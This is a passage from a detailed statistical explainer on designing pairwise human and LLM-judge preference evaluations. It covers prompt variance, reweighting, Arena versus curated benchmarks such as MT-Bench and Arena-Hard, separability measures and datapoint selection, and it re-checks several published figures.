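For example, if B's true win rate is 54% and the between-prompt variance is 0.05, its win rate on a typical prompt is about 22 points away from its average. One vote on each of 1,000 prompts then gives a standard error of 1.6 points. Ten votes on each of 100 prompts also make 1,000 judgments, but the standard error is 2.6 points, the same as from 356 prompts with one vote each. Even unlimited votes on those 100 prompts would leave a standard error of 2.2 points, so adding prompts is better than adding votes if a new prompt costs no more than another vote on an old one.

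This is the correlation problem from the earlier discussion of sample size in another form. Votes on the same prompt share its p_x, which gives them a correlation of

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_x)}{p(1-p)},$$

or 0.20 in the example. Ten votes on one prompt are then worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.20), or about 3.6 independent ones.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses the same decomposition for benchmarks that score a model's answers. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. Sampling more answers can't cut it by more than two-thirds.

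Miller's formula treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger population. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that the first term disappears if the evaluator cares only about the prompts on the list. Suppose judges always agree on each of 100 prompts, and B wins 55 of them. Repeating the evaluation on the same list would give 55% every time, but the result from a fresh list of 100 would have a standard error of 5 points. The team wants to know about future requests, so it should use the larger error.

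Wang also measured both kinds of noise on benchmarks with automatically scored answers. When two models answered the same questions, the noise from generating different answers was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging repeated answers reduced the noise considerably. Preference votes may behave differently, because noise within a prompt also includes disagreement among judges. The team could check this by collecting at least two votes on some of its prompts.

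Both variance formulas hold only if the prompts are independent. Benchmarks often break that condition by including several questions about one text, or one question in several languages. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the usual one. A preference benchmark with ten variations on each request has the same problem, because a model that wins on one variation is likely to win on the others.

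### How weights change a ranking

Under pure dilution, changing the mix of prompts changes the size of B's lead but never reverses it. When B wins on some kinds of prompts and loses on others, which model comes first depends on the weight each kind gets.

Suppose B has a margin of +0.08 on coding and −0.03 on everything else. B leads overall if coding supplies more than 27% of the decisive judgments:

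| Share of coding | B's overall margin | Model in front |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.008 | A |
| 30% | +0.003 | B |
| 60% | +0.036 | B |

The 30% row is realistic for Arena. Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of its prompts were about software development and AI, which they attribute to the kind of people who visit the site. A leaderboard weighted this way would match neither a software company's mix of prompts nor a publisher's.

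Changing the weights can greatly change models' ranks on a full leaderboard. Jung and colleagues compared the ranking on each mid-level topic with the overall ranking. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance and applied engineering, 0.70 for web front ends and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models in the data was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing.

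Some of this movement must be chance, because votes are scarce within a topic. Jung and colleagues reduce the problem by smoothing the win rates of models with few votes. At least one of their results is too large to be due to chance. The model minimax-m1 rose from 19th overall to first in math, where it won 138 decisive votes and lost 30. That win rate was more than 8 standard errors above its win rate on other topics. Across all combinations of 53 models and 53 topics, the largest deviation expected from chance alone is about 3.6 standard errors.

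An evaluator who knows which mix of requests matters can replace the benchmark's weights. Jung and colleagues built an interactive leaderboard where people select and weight topics and see how the ranking changes. They tried it in interviews with ten practitioners. Interviews can show whether practitioners find such a tool useful, but not whether the model ranked first after reweighting is the one their users would prefer.

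Reweighting also costs precision. If the team gives kind k a weight of v_k and has n_k judgments on it, the reweighted result is about as precise as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_k v_k^2/n_k}$$

judgments drawn in the right proportions. Take 1,000 judgments, 300 of them on coding, and a team whose users send 60% coding requests. The reweighted result is worth 700 judgments. For a team that cares only about SQL, 1,000 typical Arena votes would be worth six.

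The prompt-reading model of Frick and colleagues is one way to deal with such small samples, because it uses information from similar prompts. They averaged its predictions over 100 to 250 prompts in each of two categories, Chinese and math. The results agreed with held-out votes nearly as well as a leaderboard built from all the category's training votes did. But the model can rate only models that already have votes, so it would not help with a new private version like B.

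Both methods assume that the margin on each kind of prompt carries over from the benchmark to the team's users. If Arena's coding prompts mostly ask for small games and the team's users maintain old databases, giving coding the right weight will not make the result apply to those users.

### Repeated prompts and equilibrium ratings

A prompt that appears many times counts many times in the average. Jung and colleagues found 205 versions of a question asking how many r's are in "strawberry", which people use to test chatbots, and over 1,000 prompts that were only greetings. Visitors picked a winner on 79% of the greetings, compared with 72.5% of all prompts, so discarding ties does not remove greetings from the data.

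Such prompts affect the average margin only in proportion to their share of the votes, which limits the distortion of rankings that worries Jung and colleagues. The strawberry questions are 0.15% of the votes, so even if one model won all of them, they could add at most 0.0008 to its margin, or about half an Elo point. If greetings have a margin of 0, they raise the number of judgments needed by less than 2%. Repetition is a much greater danger on a small benchmark, since 205 copies would make up 41% of a 500-prompt list.

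Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, propose ratings that ignore repetition completely. They replace the average with a game among three players. The "king" player chooses a model, the "rebel" player chooses a model to compete with it, and the prompt player chooses a prompt. A judge's preference between the two responses, on a scale from −1 to 1, determines the payoffs:

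- The king player receives the judge's preference for its model.
- The rebel player receives the opposite amount, or −1 if it chose the same model as the king.
- The prompt player receives the size of the preference, whichever model won, so it does best with prompts that separate the two models.

Each player may choose at random, with some probability for each option. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own probabilities. A model's rating is the amount the king player would gain or lose by switching to that model while the other two keep their equilibrium probabilities.

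Repeated prompts can affect these ratings, although they should not, since copies of a prompt give the prompt player no new options. This happens because a game can have many equilibria, and the usual rule selects the one whose probabilities are spread most evenly over the options. With one copy of prompt X and ten copies of prompt Y, an even spread gives Y a probability of 10/11 in total. Liu and colleagues devised a measure of spread that treats identical options as one, so that X and Y get a half each.

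Liu and colleagues tested the method on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, with 17 models and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. On the original prompts, the game produced nearly the same ranking as Elo, with a few models moving by one or two places. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the top-ranked model, did badly. With 250 copies, a third of the enlarged list, Gemini had already fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it was still first in the game's ranking with 500. When they used the ordinary measure of spread, the copies changed the game's ranking as well.

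Liu and colleagues also simulated what happens when developers repeatedly release whichever new model scores highest. Under Elo, the models increasingly specialized in the skill that the initial prompts emphasized. Adding prompts chosen because they separated the models well made the specialization worse. Under the equilibrium ratings, models continued to improve across all the skills. The simulation assumes that skills are independent and that developers pursue only their rating, so it shows a possible incentive rather than what has happened to real models.

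The protection is exact only for exact copies, although Liu and colleagues report that rankings change gradually when copies are only similar. The judge may favor its own responses, as they acknowledge, and in this experiment the judge was also the top-ranked model. The method also needs a result for every pair of models on every prompt. Eight ratings for each of 136 pairs on 500 prompts comes to 544,000 ratings, which is feasible with an automated judge but not with people. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers another rating that is immune to copies, works for games with any number of players, and does not require choosing among equilibria.

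A deeper objection is that repetition is sometimes informative. If a fifth of the team's users ask for help with debugging, those requests should count for a fifth of the result, even if they are similar. Liu and colleagues note that ignoring repeated votes goes against the spirit of voting theory. Their ratings give the most weight to prompts that separate the strongest models, so they don't estimate how often the team's users would prefer B. To estimate that, the team should remove copies that got into the benchmark by accident and keep the repetition that comes from its users.

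## Open-ended and curated prompts compared

Lee argues that curated benchmarks produce larger margins than open-ended evaluations. This is plausible because their designers can leave out greetings, trivia and other prompts that most models handle equally well. If an evaluator can't afford enough judgments for an open-ended comparison, Lee advises switching to a curated benchmark or reporting the comparison as underpowered. The team, whose 4-point margin requires 1,642 judgments, could save a lot of money by switching.

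### Lee's case for curated prompts

Lee compared MT-Bench with Chatbot Arena at equal budgets. For each pair of models, Lee repeatedly drew exactly 50 or 100 judgments at random and calculated how many standard errors the measured win rate was from 50%:

$$z = \frac{|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}|}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}}.$$

A larger z means a difference that is easier to detect, and 1.96 is the usual cutoff for significance.

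| Judgments per pair | z | Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Median | 3.87 | 6.56 |
| 50 | 10th percentile | 0.85 | 1.44 |
| 100 | Median | 6.09 | 9.27 |
| 100 | 10th percentile | 1.21 | 2.47 |

MT-Bench is ahead in every row, and extra votes can't be the reason.

To find out why, Lee took the model pairs that appear in both datasets and measured how much each pair's win rate varied from prompt to prompt. The median variance was 0.102 on Arena and 0.066 on MT-Bench, and for the typical pair it was about 1.5 times as high on Arena. Lee concludes that curated prompts make preferences more consistent, so each judgment provides more information. On this view, MT-Bench's design gives up breadth for clearer differences between models and does not artificially inflate its margins.

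### Two sets of margins that disagree

Lee's z values don't match the margins in the rest of the paper. Solving the formula for the margin gives

$$\delta = \frac{z}{2\sqrt{n+z^2}}.$$

At 50 judgments, the median z values correspond to margins of 0.24 on Arena (37 of 50 votes for the preferred model) and 0.34 on MT-Bench (42 of 50). In Lee's main analysis, however, Arena has the larger median.

| | Arena | MT-Bench |
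|---|---|---|
| Median margin, main analysis | 0.321 | 0.285 |
| Median margin implied by z, 50 judgments | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Median margin implied by z, 100 judgments | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 10th-percentile margin, main analysis | 0.082 | 0.047 |
| 10th-percentile margin implied by z, 50 judgments | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The near-tie shares in the main analysis, 17.6% on Arena and 20% on MT-Bench, don't favor MT-Bench either.

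The two analyses probably cover different Arena pairs. Lee lists 29,200 Arena subsamples of 50 judgments, 20,400 of 100, and 3,000 MT-Bench subsamples of each size. Those counts fit 200 subsamples per pair, which would mean 146 Arena pairs at 50 judgments, 102 at 100, and 15 MT-Bench pairs at both sizes. The main analysis includes only the 34 Arena pairs with at least 200 judgments. Arena's median margin is 0.321 for pairs with at least 200 judgments, 0.26 with at least 100, and 0.24 with at least 50. This fits Lee's observation that pairs with a clear winner attracted more votes.

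The shift in MT-Bench's median from 0.285 to 0.34 is harder to explain, because the counts imply that both figures come from the same 15 pairs, and random subsampling is unlikely to move the median that far. Another mismatch appears in Lee's appendix on ties, where the 10th-percentile margin for Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive judgments is 0.133, not 0.082.

Arena has the larger median margin among heavily sampled pairs, but MT-Bench has the larger one when lightly sampled Arena pairs are included. Neither result isolates the effect of the prompts, because the two benchmarks also compare different models. MT-Bench's 15 pairs all come from six models, and models that are further apart in ability will have larger margins on almost any prompts.

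The same problem affects a second piece of evidence for MT-Bench. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first. On MT-Bench, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 human votes (2.74%) to put Claude-v1 above GPT-4. On Arena, removing 2 of 57,477 votes (0.003%) was enough to change which of two GPT-4 preview versions ranked first. In those two votes, the same preview had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because of its expert judges and carefully designed prompts.

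The choice of models is a simpler explanation. If two models meet in n decisive votes, the leader is ahead by 2δn votes, so removing that many of its wins erases the lead. The result depends heavily on how close the top two models are, and Arena's top two were successive previews of one model. The percentage also shrinks when most of the votes involve other models, as they do on a leaderboard with at least 45 models. Huang and colleagues ran the same check on sports results, which involve no prompts, and the percentages varied almost as widely. They had to remove 17 of 109,892 basketball games (0.016%) and 6 of 278 tennis matches (2.16%).

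### What the ratio of 1.5 measures

Lee's variance comparison covers only model pairs that appear in both datasets, so it avoids the problem of different models. However, the datasets have different numbers of votes per prompt. For a given pair, Arena almost always has one vote per prompt, while MT-Bench averages about 2.8, counting ties (3,355 votes across 15 pairs and 80 questions).

Averaging the votes on a prompt divides the variance from voter disagreement by the number of votes, but leaves real differences between prompts unchanged. Lee's Arena figure therefore includes all of the variance from voter disagreement, while the MT-Bench figure includes only part of it.

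Suppose people's preferences between two models are equally consistent on both benchmarks, and a single vote has a variance of 0.102, half of which comes from real differences between prompts. The measured variance is then 0.102 with one vote per prompt and 0.051 + 0.051/2.8 = 0.069 with 2.8 votes per prompt. The ratio is 1.47, almost exactly what Lee found, so the difference in votes per prompt could produce that ratio without any difference in consistency.

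This inference from Lee's published figures assumes that real differences between prompts make up half of the variance. If they made up more, the number of votes would explain only part of the ratio. Repeated votes on Arena's prompts would show the actual share, but the dataset has almost none.

Lee also reports a median within-prompt variance of 0.015 for MT-Bench, which allows a rough correction. Combined with the 0.066, it gives a variance for a single MT-Bench vote of about 0.08 to 0.11, depending on whether the 0.015 describes one vote or the average of a prompt's votes. The variance on Arena is 0.102. Since the variance of one vote is p(1 − p), the typical matched pair has a margin of about 0.38 on Arena and 0.38 to 0.41 on MT-Bench. MT-Bench therefore has at most a small advantage.

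Lee's explanation also conflicts with Lee's own measure of the evidence in a judgment. That measure depends on the average squared margin across prompts, which equals δ² + Var(p_x), so for a given overall margin, prompts that differ more from one another provide more evidence. With one vote per prompt, those differences also add no noise to the win rate. Curated prompts make a difference between models easier to detect only if they raise the average margin. Comparing the matched pairs' margins on the two benchmarks would test this directly.

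A like-for-like comparison would use the same models, judges, question and number of votes per prompt. Two votes on each prompt would be enough to measure consistency, because the covariance between two independent votes on a prompt equals Var(p_x). Measuring the margins precisely would take more work. If judges preferred a model 75% of the time on one set of prompts and 80% on the other, detecting the difference with 90% power would take about 1,460 decisive judgments on each set.

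Using the same judges matters because changing them can shift a margin as much as any difference in Lee's comparison. The experts in Chiang and colleagues' test gave GPT-4 Turbo a margin up to 0.13 larger than Arena's visitors did, although the experts also followed different instructions. MT-Bench's graders were mostly graduate students, so its margins could differ from Arena's even with identical prompts.

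### Broad and targeted prompts for the same models

The cleanest published comparison of prompts uses an automated judge. Li and colleagues compared the 500 selected prompts of Arena-Hard with two random sets of 500 Arena prompts, using the same 20 models and one judgment per prompt. Separability, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap, was 80.5% on the selected prompts and 74.7% and 76.3% on the random sets. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so the selected prompts separated 8 to 11 more pairs than the random ones. The gain was larger on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, where separability was 86.7% with 250 selected prompts and 75.6% with 250 random ones.

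These comparisons are informative because the sets are the same size. In the same paper, Chatbot Arena separated 85.8% of the pairs among 20 models and MT-Bench separated only 22.6%, but Arena had over 10,000 prompts per model while MT-Bench had 160 scores, so the gap doesn't show how much open-ended prompts helped.

The best evidence from human votes comes from LMArena's categories. *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* describes a leaderboard, launched in November 2025, for prompts that seem to come from people with deep expertise in their field. A language model tags these prompts without seeing any responses, so the selection can't favor prompts on which the responses happened to differ. LMArena compared the range of scores among the top 30 models on all prompts, hard prompts and expert prompts, using equal numbers of votes.

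| Prompts | Share of Arena's prompts | Score range of the top 30 | Relative number of judgments needed | Relative number of Arena votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 56 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard | About 33% | 66 | 0.72 | 2.2 |
| Expert | 5.5% | 84 | 0.44 | 8.1 |

The last two columns are calculations that assume every gap between models grows in proportion to the range. Under that assumption, expert prompts make gaps 1.5 times as large, which cuts the number of judgments needed by more than half. A team that chooses its own prompts would get the full reduction, but Arena has to wait for visitors to send expert prompts and collects about 18 votes for every one it can use. On the expert leaderboard at launch, the first model was 17 points ahead of the second, with an uncertainty of about 31 points if the errors in the two ratings are independent.

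A targeted set of prompts can also reverse the ranking of two models. In the December 2025 data behind LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, Grok 4.1 was 5 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 in the general ratings, but Opus was 105 points ahead on expert prompts.

| Prompts | Model in front | Elo gap | Preference margin | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Grok 4.1 | 5 | 0.007 | 50,800 |
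| Expert | Claude Opus 4.5 | 105 | 0.147 | 122 |

These two results are compatible. Expert prompts make up only about 5.5% of all prompts, so a margin of 0.147 on them adds 0.008 to the overall margin. If the general ratings cover all prompts, an advantage of only 0.016 on the rest would put Grok slightly ahead overall.

This pair is an extreme case, because Opus 4.5 gained 85 points on expert prompts, the most of the 139 models in the analysis. The median change was a gain of 15 points for models that reason at length before answering and a loss of 9 for the others. If a typical model of each type had the same general rating, the two would be 24 points apart on expert prompts, and detecting that gap would take about 2,200 judgments.

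*Hard Prompts* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) gives an earlier example. The small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct was about level with an early GPT-4 on all English prompts but ranked much lower on the hard ones alone. The paper suggests that the model struggled with the added complexity.

In Arena, the person who writes a prompt also judges the responses, so differences between categories can come from the judges as well as the prompts. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) analyzed over 100,000 side-by-side comparisons from Scale's Showdown platform and found that people's professions, as well as their topics, strongly shape which models they prefer. Some of the 105-point gap may therefore come from what experts like in a response, and the gap might shrink if other people judged the same prompts.

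Specialized leaderboards can differ in protocol as well. A June 2026 newsletter by Doroshenko reported a 98-point lead for Claude Fable 5 over Claude Opus 4.7 on Arena's code leaderboard. In a later snapshot of Arena's text leaderboard, Fable 5 was one point ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. People on the web-development leaderboard compare apps the models built, so a larger gap there can't be attributed to the prompts alone.

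Narrowing the prompts doesn't always widen the gap between two models. For example, the two Gemini 4 models at the top of Arena's text leaderboard were closer together on software and IT prompts than on all prompts. A targeted set widens the gap only when it tests something the two models do differently.

### What each kind of benchmark is good for

The best reason to use open-ended prompts is that nobody has to guess what users will ask. If a new version of a model has become worse at something its developers never thought to test, a random sample of real requests will include that task in proportion to how often it comes up. An evaluator can also filter a broad sample afterward to study a narrower area, such as expert work. LMArena compared its expert leaderboard with GDPval, OpenAI's curated benchmark of professional tasks. For the five models it could compare most directly, the two rankings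 matched except that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places, and those two were only 4 points apart on Arena. Five models are too few to show that filtering can replace expert curation, but the agreement is encouraging. GDPval can't be filtered into a sample of everyday requests, because it contains only professional tasks.

Curated prompts let an evaluator run exactly the same test again. If the team evaluates B this month and a later version, C, next month, a fixed list ensures that any difference in results doesn't come from different prompts. It also lets the team focus its judgments on the skill it tried to improve. Lee recommends curated benchmarks for ranking models or testing individual changes on a small budget, and open-ended ones for learning how a model will do in real use.

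Open-ended evaluations lack that stability because their mix of prompts changes. About 20% of Arena's prompts met at least six of the seven criteria for hard prompts in May 2024, and about a third did by late 2025, although a change in the labeling may account for some of the increase. Arena's own decisions also change the mix. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models since March 2026, and it began counting those votes in May. The prompts in these chats tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. Arena counts only the votes from these chats that name a winner, so the new source also changes the share of ties.

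The weakness of a curated list is that it is small. With 80 prompts and a between-prompt variance of 0.05, an evaluator who wants to generalize to similar prompts cannot reliably detect a margin below 0.08, no matter how many people vote on each prompt.

### Why a margin from one cannot budget the other

Suppose the team tries B on a curated list with many debugging tasks and measures a margin of 0.08. The formula gives a sample size of 411 judgments, so the team collects 411 on its users' ordinary requests. If the margin on those requests is 0.04, the team needs four times as many judgments. With only 411, the test has a 37% chance of detecting the improvement, and the team may wrongly conclude that it disappeared in real use.

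Lee warns about this error, arguing that curated benchmarks have larger margins and so make open-ended differences look too easy to detect. But the error can go in either direction, since Arena had the larger median margin in Lee's main analysis. A team that measured a margin of 0.01 on its general traffic might give up on a comparison that seemed to need 26,300 judgments, when a targeted set with a margin of 0.10 would need 263. For Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1, a team that used the expert margin to plan a general comparison would budget for less than 1/400 of the judgments it needed and would predict the wrong winner.

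Even two samples from the same platform may not be comparable. Lee's Arena margins come from votes that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023, before Arena changed its sources of prompts and its leading models became so close. These margins are a poor guide to how many votes an Arena comparison would need today.

According to Lee, a team can use an existing benchmark to plan a new evaluation if the two have similar prompts and protocols. If only the mix of prompts differs, the team can reweight the benchmark's margins to match its own users' requests before setting a budget.

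## Choosing prompts on which models differ

Votes on prompts where versions A and B do equally well dilute B's lead, so the team could detect that lead with fewer votes by leaving those prompts out. But it would have to identify them before anyone votes, and every method for doing so relies on a substitute for human preferences, such as how different the responses look, how hard the prompt seems, or how an automated metric scores the responses.

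### Instance separability

In *Compare without Despair*, Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024) measure separability, which is how distinguishable two models' responses to one prompt are. The name "instance separability" distinguishes this from benchmark separability, which concerns confidence intervals across a whole benchmark.

The evaluator samples several responses to the prompt from each model (Ghosh and colleagues used five) and scores the similarity of every pair of responses with a text-comparison program. Let s_AA be the average similarity among A's own responses, s_BB the same for B, and s_AB the average similarity between A's responses and B's. Instance separability is then

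$$\max(s_{AA},\, s_{BB}) - s_{AB}.$$

Suppose each version explains inflation to a child twice. A's two explanations have a similarity of 0.80 and B's have 0.60. The four pairs with one explanation from each version have similarities of 0.55, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.45, which average 0.50. The separability is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. Here it is next to two other made-up prompts:

| Prompt | Within A | Within B | Between A and B | Instance separability |
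|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain inflation to a child | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Convert five miles to kilometers | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Write a short poem | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The unit conversion has a low value because all the responses are nearly identical. The poems have a low value because each version's poems vary so much that a reader couldn't tell which version wrote a given poem. In both cases, a vote depends heavily on which responses the judge happens to see.

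To test the measure, Ghosh and colleagues hired 30 people to read news articles and chat dialogues, each with five pairs of summaries. All five pairs compared the same two models, and for each pair the rater chose one summary or declared no preference. The study covered four combinations of models and texts, with 50 texts per combination and three raters per text, which makes 600 sets of five ratings. A set is inconsistent if the rater preferred each model's summary at least once.

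On the 100 news articles, raters picked the same model in all five pairs only 46% of the time. This doesn't show that most preferences were arbitrary, because five pairs give a rater several chances to deviate. Ignoring ties, the result would be about 46% if raters preferred one model's summaries 86% of the time. It would also be 46% if they were completely consistent on 42% of the articles and chose at random on the rest.

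Consistency rose with separability. Most rating sets were inconsistent when separability was 0.2 or less, and fewer than half were inconsistent around 0.4 in all four combinations. Three automated judges showed a similar trend overall. The study covered only summaries, and some combinations were easier than others at the same separability. Raters were always more consistent about GPT-3.5 and FLAN-T5-XXL, two very different models, than about the other pairs.

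However, consistent ratings do not guarantee a large preference margin. A rater could choose A's summary five times on one article and B's five times on the next. The ratings for each article would be perfectly consistent, but the margin across the two would be 0. Instance separability is high wherever the responses differ, regardless of which model is better, so choosing separable prompts can increase both gains and losses.

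Ghosh and colleagues also used separability to weight votes in an Elo rating, and describe the result as a pilot. With their settings, a vote on a prompt with a separability of 0.7 moves the ratings about 3.7 times as much as a vote on one with 0.2. The weighting narrowed the gaps between models, which they took as a sign that the models were more alike than they appeared in the ordinary ratings. But Elo ratings start out equal and move a little with each vote, so giving many votes less weight would narrow the gaps whether or not the models were more alike.

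Choosing prompts by dissimilarity did poorly in a more direct test. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, took three collections of existing votes and measured how many votes each selection method needed to decide which of two models was better. Favoring prompts whose two responses had little wording in common required fewer votes than random selection in only 41% to 44% of trials. The method ignored how much each model's own responses vary, so this is not quite a test of instance separability. The result still suggests that different wording is a poor guide to whether people will prefer one response, since two cover letters, for example, can share few phrases and be equally good.

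Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had more success using a language model to read the prompts and earlier votes and predict which prompts would favor each model. This method needed fewer votes than random selection in 57% to 59% of trials. The advantage was small, and on one of the three collections it was about one standard error.

### Arena-Hard and benchmark separability

The designers of Arena-Hard selected prompts by how demanding they are. BenchBuilder, the software that Li and colleagues built for this, needs only the text of the prompts, so it can prepare a benchmark for models that don't exist yet. Before sorting the Arena prompts into topics, it removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and prompts in languages other than English. The seven qualities that GPT-4 Turbo then looked for, each worth one point, were:

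- a specific request
- a need for domain knowledge
- complexity
- problem-solving
- creativity
- a need for technical accuracy
- a real-world application

GPT-4 Turbo scored the prompts, at a cost of about $500. To be kept, a prompt needed at least six points, and its topic had to average at least five. Greetings averaged 2.7 and questions about US presidents averaged 3.2, so both topics were dropped. A topic about image-processing software averaged 5.5 and passed.

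To check that the points identify useful prompts, Li and colleagues drew 50 prompts at each score and compared three pairs of models, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The win rates moved further from 50% as the score rose. Each pair had a clearly stronger model, such as GPT-4 against Llama-2-70b-chat, so the test shows that demanding prompts make large gaps in ability easier to see. Two versions of one model might instead differ in tone, which demanding prompts would not necessarily make more visible.

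Arena-Hard's benchmark separability was 87.4%, meaning that the 95% intervals for the models' win rates did not overlap for 166 of the 190 pairs among the 20 models. Li and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling the judgments 100 times and recomputing each model's win rate against the GPT-4 baseline.

Requiring that confidence intervals not overlap is stricter than an ordinary significance test. Two independent intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the estimates differ by about 2.8 standard errors of the difference, compared with the usual 1.96. On Arena-Hard, a model with a win rate near 50% has an interval of about 2.5 points in each direction, so two such models must be about 5 points apart to count as separated. Two versions that won 50% and 54% against the baseline would not count, despite the benchmark's high overall rate of separation. Most of the 166 separated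 pairs were much easier to tell apart than two successive versions of a model, since the 20 models ranged from Llama-2-70b-chat to GPT-4 Turbo.

The 87.4% comes from both selecting prompts and judging each one twice. In the comparison with random prompts, which used one judgment per prompt, the selected prompts reached only 80.5%. The full benchmark's second judgment separates 13 more pairs, a gain at least as large as the 8 to 11 pairs from selecting the prompts.

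### Why rank correlation can hide poor resolution

Developers often judge a benchmark by how closely its ranking of models matches Chatbot Arena's. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. In Li and colleagues' data, MT-Bench had a correlation of 0.899 with Arena, close to Arena-Hard's 0.932, but MT-Bench separated only 43 of the 190 model pairs. Arena reported in a post about Arena-Hard that MT-Bench's agreement with its rankings drops from 91.3% to 22.6% when confidence intervals are considered.

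Rank correlation hides this weakness because it depends mostly on models that are far apart. Suppose a benchmark ranks 20 models but swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list. It orders ten pairs of neighbors incorrectly, yet its correlation with the true ranking is still 0.985. A developer comparing two versions of one model needs the benchmark to order neighbors correctly. The correlation also ignores uncertainty, so it would not change if every model's interval were twice as wide.

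High separability has the opposite weakness, since it does not show that the ranking is right. A benchmark that rewarded longer responses could separate nearly every pair of models, so evaluators need both measures.

Raju, Jain and colleagues (2024) report in *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* that, among ten highly rated models, Arena-Hard separated 80% of pairs but had a rank correlation of only 0.187 with Chatbot Arena. The correlation is probably an error, because they also report 75.5% agreement between the two rankings, which means that at least 34 of the 45 pairs were in the same order. Two rankings of ten models that agree on that many pairs can't have a correlation lower than 0.33.

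Li and colleagues' comparison with random prompts is better evidence about whether selection damages a ranking. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the ranking from the selected prompts correlated at 0.947 with Arena's, compared with 0.647 and 0.725 for two random sets of Arena prompts. This is surprising because the random sets were closer to Arena's own mix. One possible explanation is that GPT-4 Turbo and Arena's visitors disagree more about easy prompts. If so, selection helped by removing prompts that this judge handled badly, and the benefit might not carry over to human judges.

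Matching a ranking is also a weaker requirement than estimating a win rate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their seven qualities may favor technical prompts. If B improved at programming and got slightly worse at conversation, Arena-Hard could show a large gain that most of the team's users would not notice. In 2025, after critics cited a 112% gain on Arena-Hard as evidence about Chatbot Arena, LMArena made a similar point about its own benchmark in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, objecting that Arena-Hard is a static set of 500 items with an automated judge and is "not representative of Chatbot Arena."

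Arena-Hard v2.0 has since replaced the original, and LMArena's *arena-hard-viewer* added the v2.0 data in spring 2025. According to SourcePulse, the judges are now GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. The new version also has 250 creative writing prompts, which make it less technical. The 87.4% figure comes from the original prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and models from early 2024, so it does not apply to v2.0.

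### Selecting with an automated metric

If the models have already written their responses, an automated metric can score them all cheaply, and the evaluator can use the scores to decide which prompts deserve human attention. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, compared several rules for doing this. Three of them are:

- **Metric variance:** choose prompts on which the models' scores differ most.
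- **Metric consistency:** choose prompts on which the scores rank the models in nearly the same order as on the whole set.
- **Output diversity:** choose prompts on which the models' responses are least similar. This rule needs no quality metric.

An example with three models shows how variance and consistency differ. Suppose the metric ranks them X, Y, Z on the whole set.

| Prompt | X's score | Y's score | Z's score | Variance | Consistency |
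|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.007 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.06 | −1 |

The variance rule rates prompts 2 and 3 equally useful. The consistency rule favors prompts 1 and 2 and ranks prompt 3 last because it reverses the usual order.

Zouhar and colleagues tested the rules on existing human ratings of machine translations in nine language pairs and of 17 models' summaries of 100 texts. They used each rule to select part of each dataset, ranked the models by the human ratings on that part, and compared that ranking with the one from all the ratings. The table gives the amount of data each rule needed to match the accuracy of random selection.

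| Rule | Translation | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 100% | 100% |
| Metric variance | 81.0% | 82.8% |
| Metric consistency | 71.4% | 70.6% |
| Output diversity | 76.8% | 88.7% |

The best result for translation, a saving of 29%, is useful but modest, equivalent to making every preference margin about 18% larger. Counting items can also overstate the savings, because some items take longer to judge than others. In one translation dataset, some took less than 10 seconds and others more than 3 minutes, and texts that were harder for models tended to take longer. Zouhar and colleagues therefore also tested a version that accounts for estimated judging time.

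The rules depend on a good metric. Zouhar and colleagues found that selecting prompts with simple metrics, which count matching words or characters, worked no better than selecting them at random. Even a good metric can miss faults. If B invents citations and the metric gives fluent text high scores, those responses will score well, and the evaluator may never send them to a human judge. Screening prompts with an automated judge carries the same risk.

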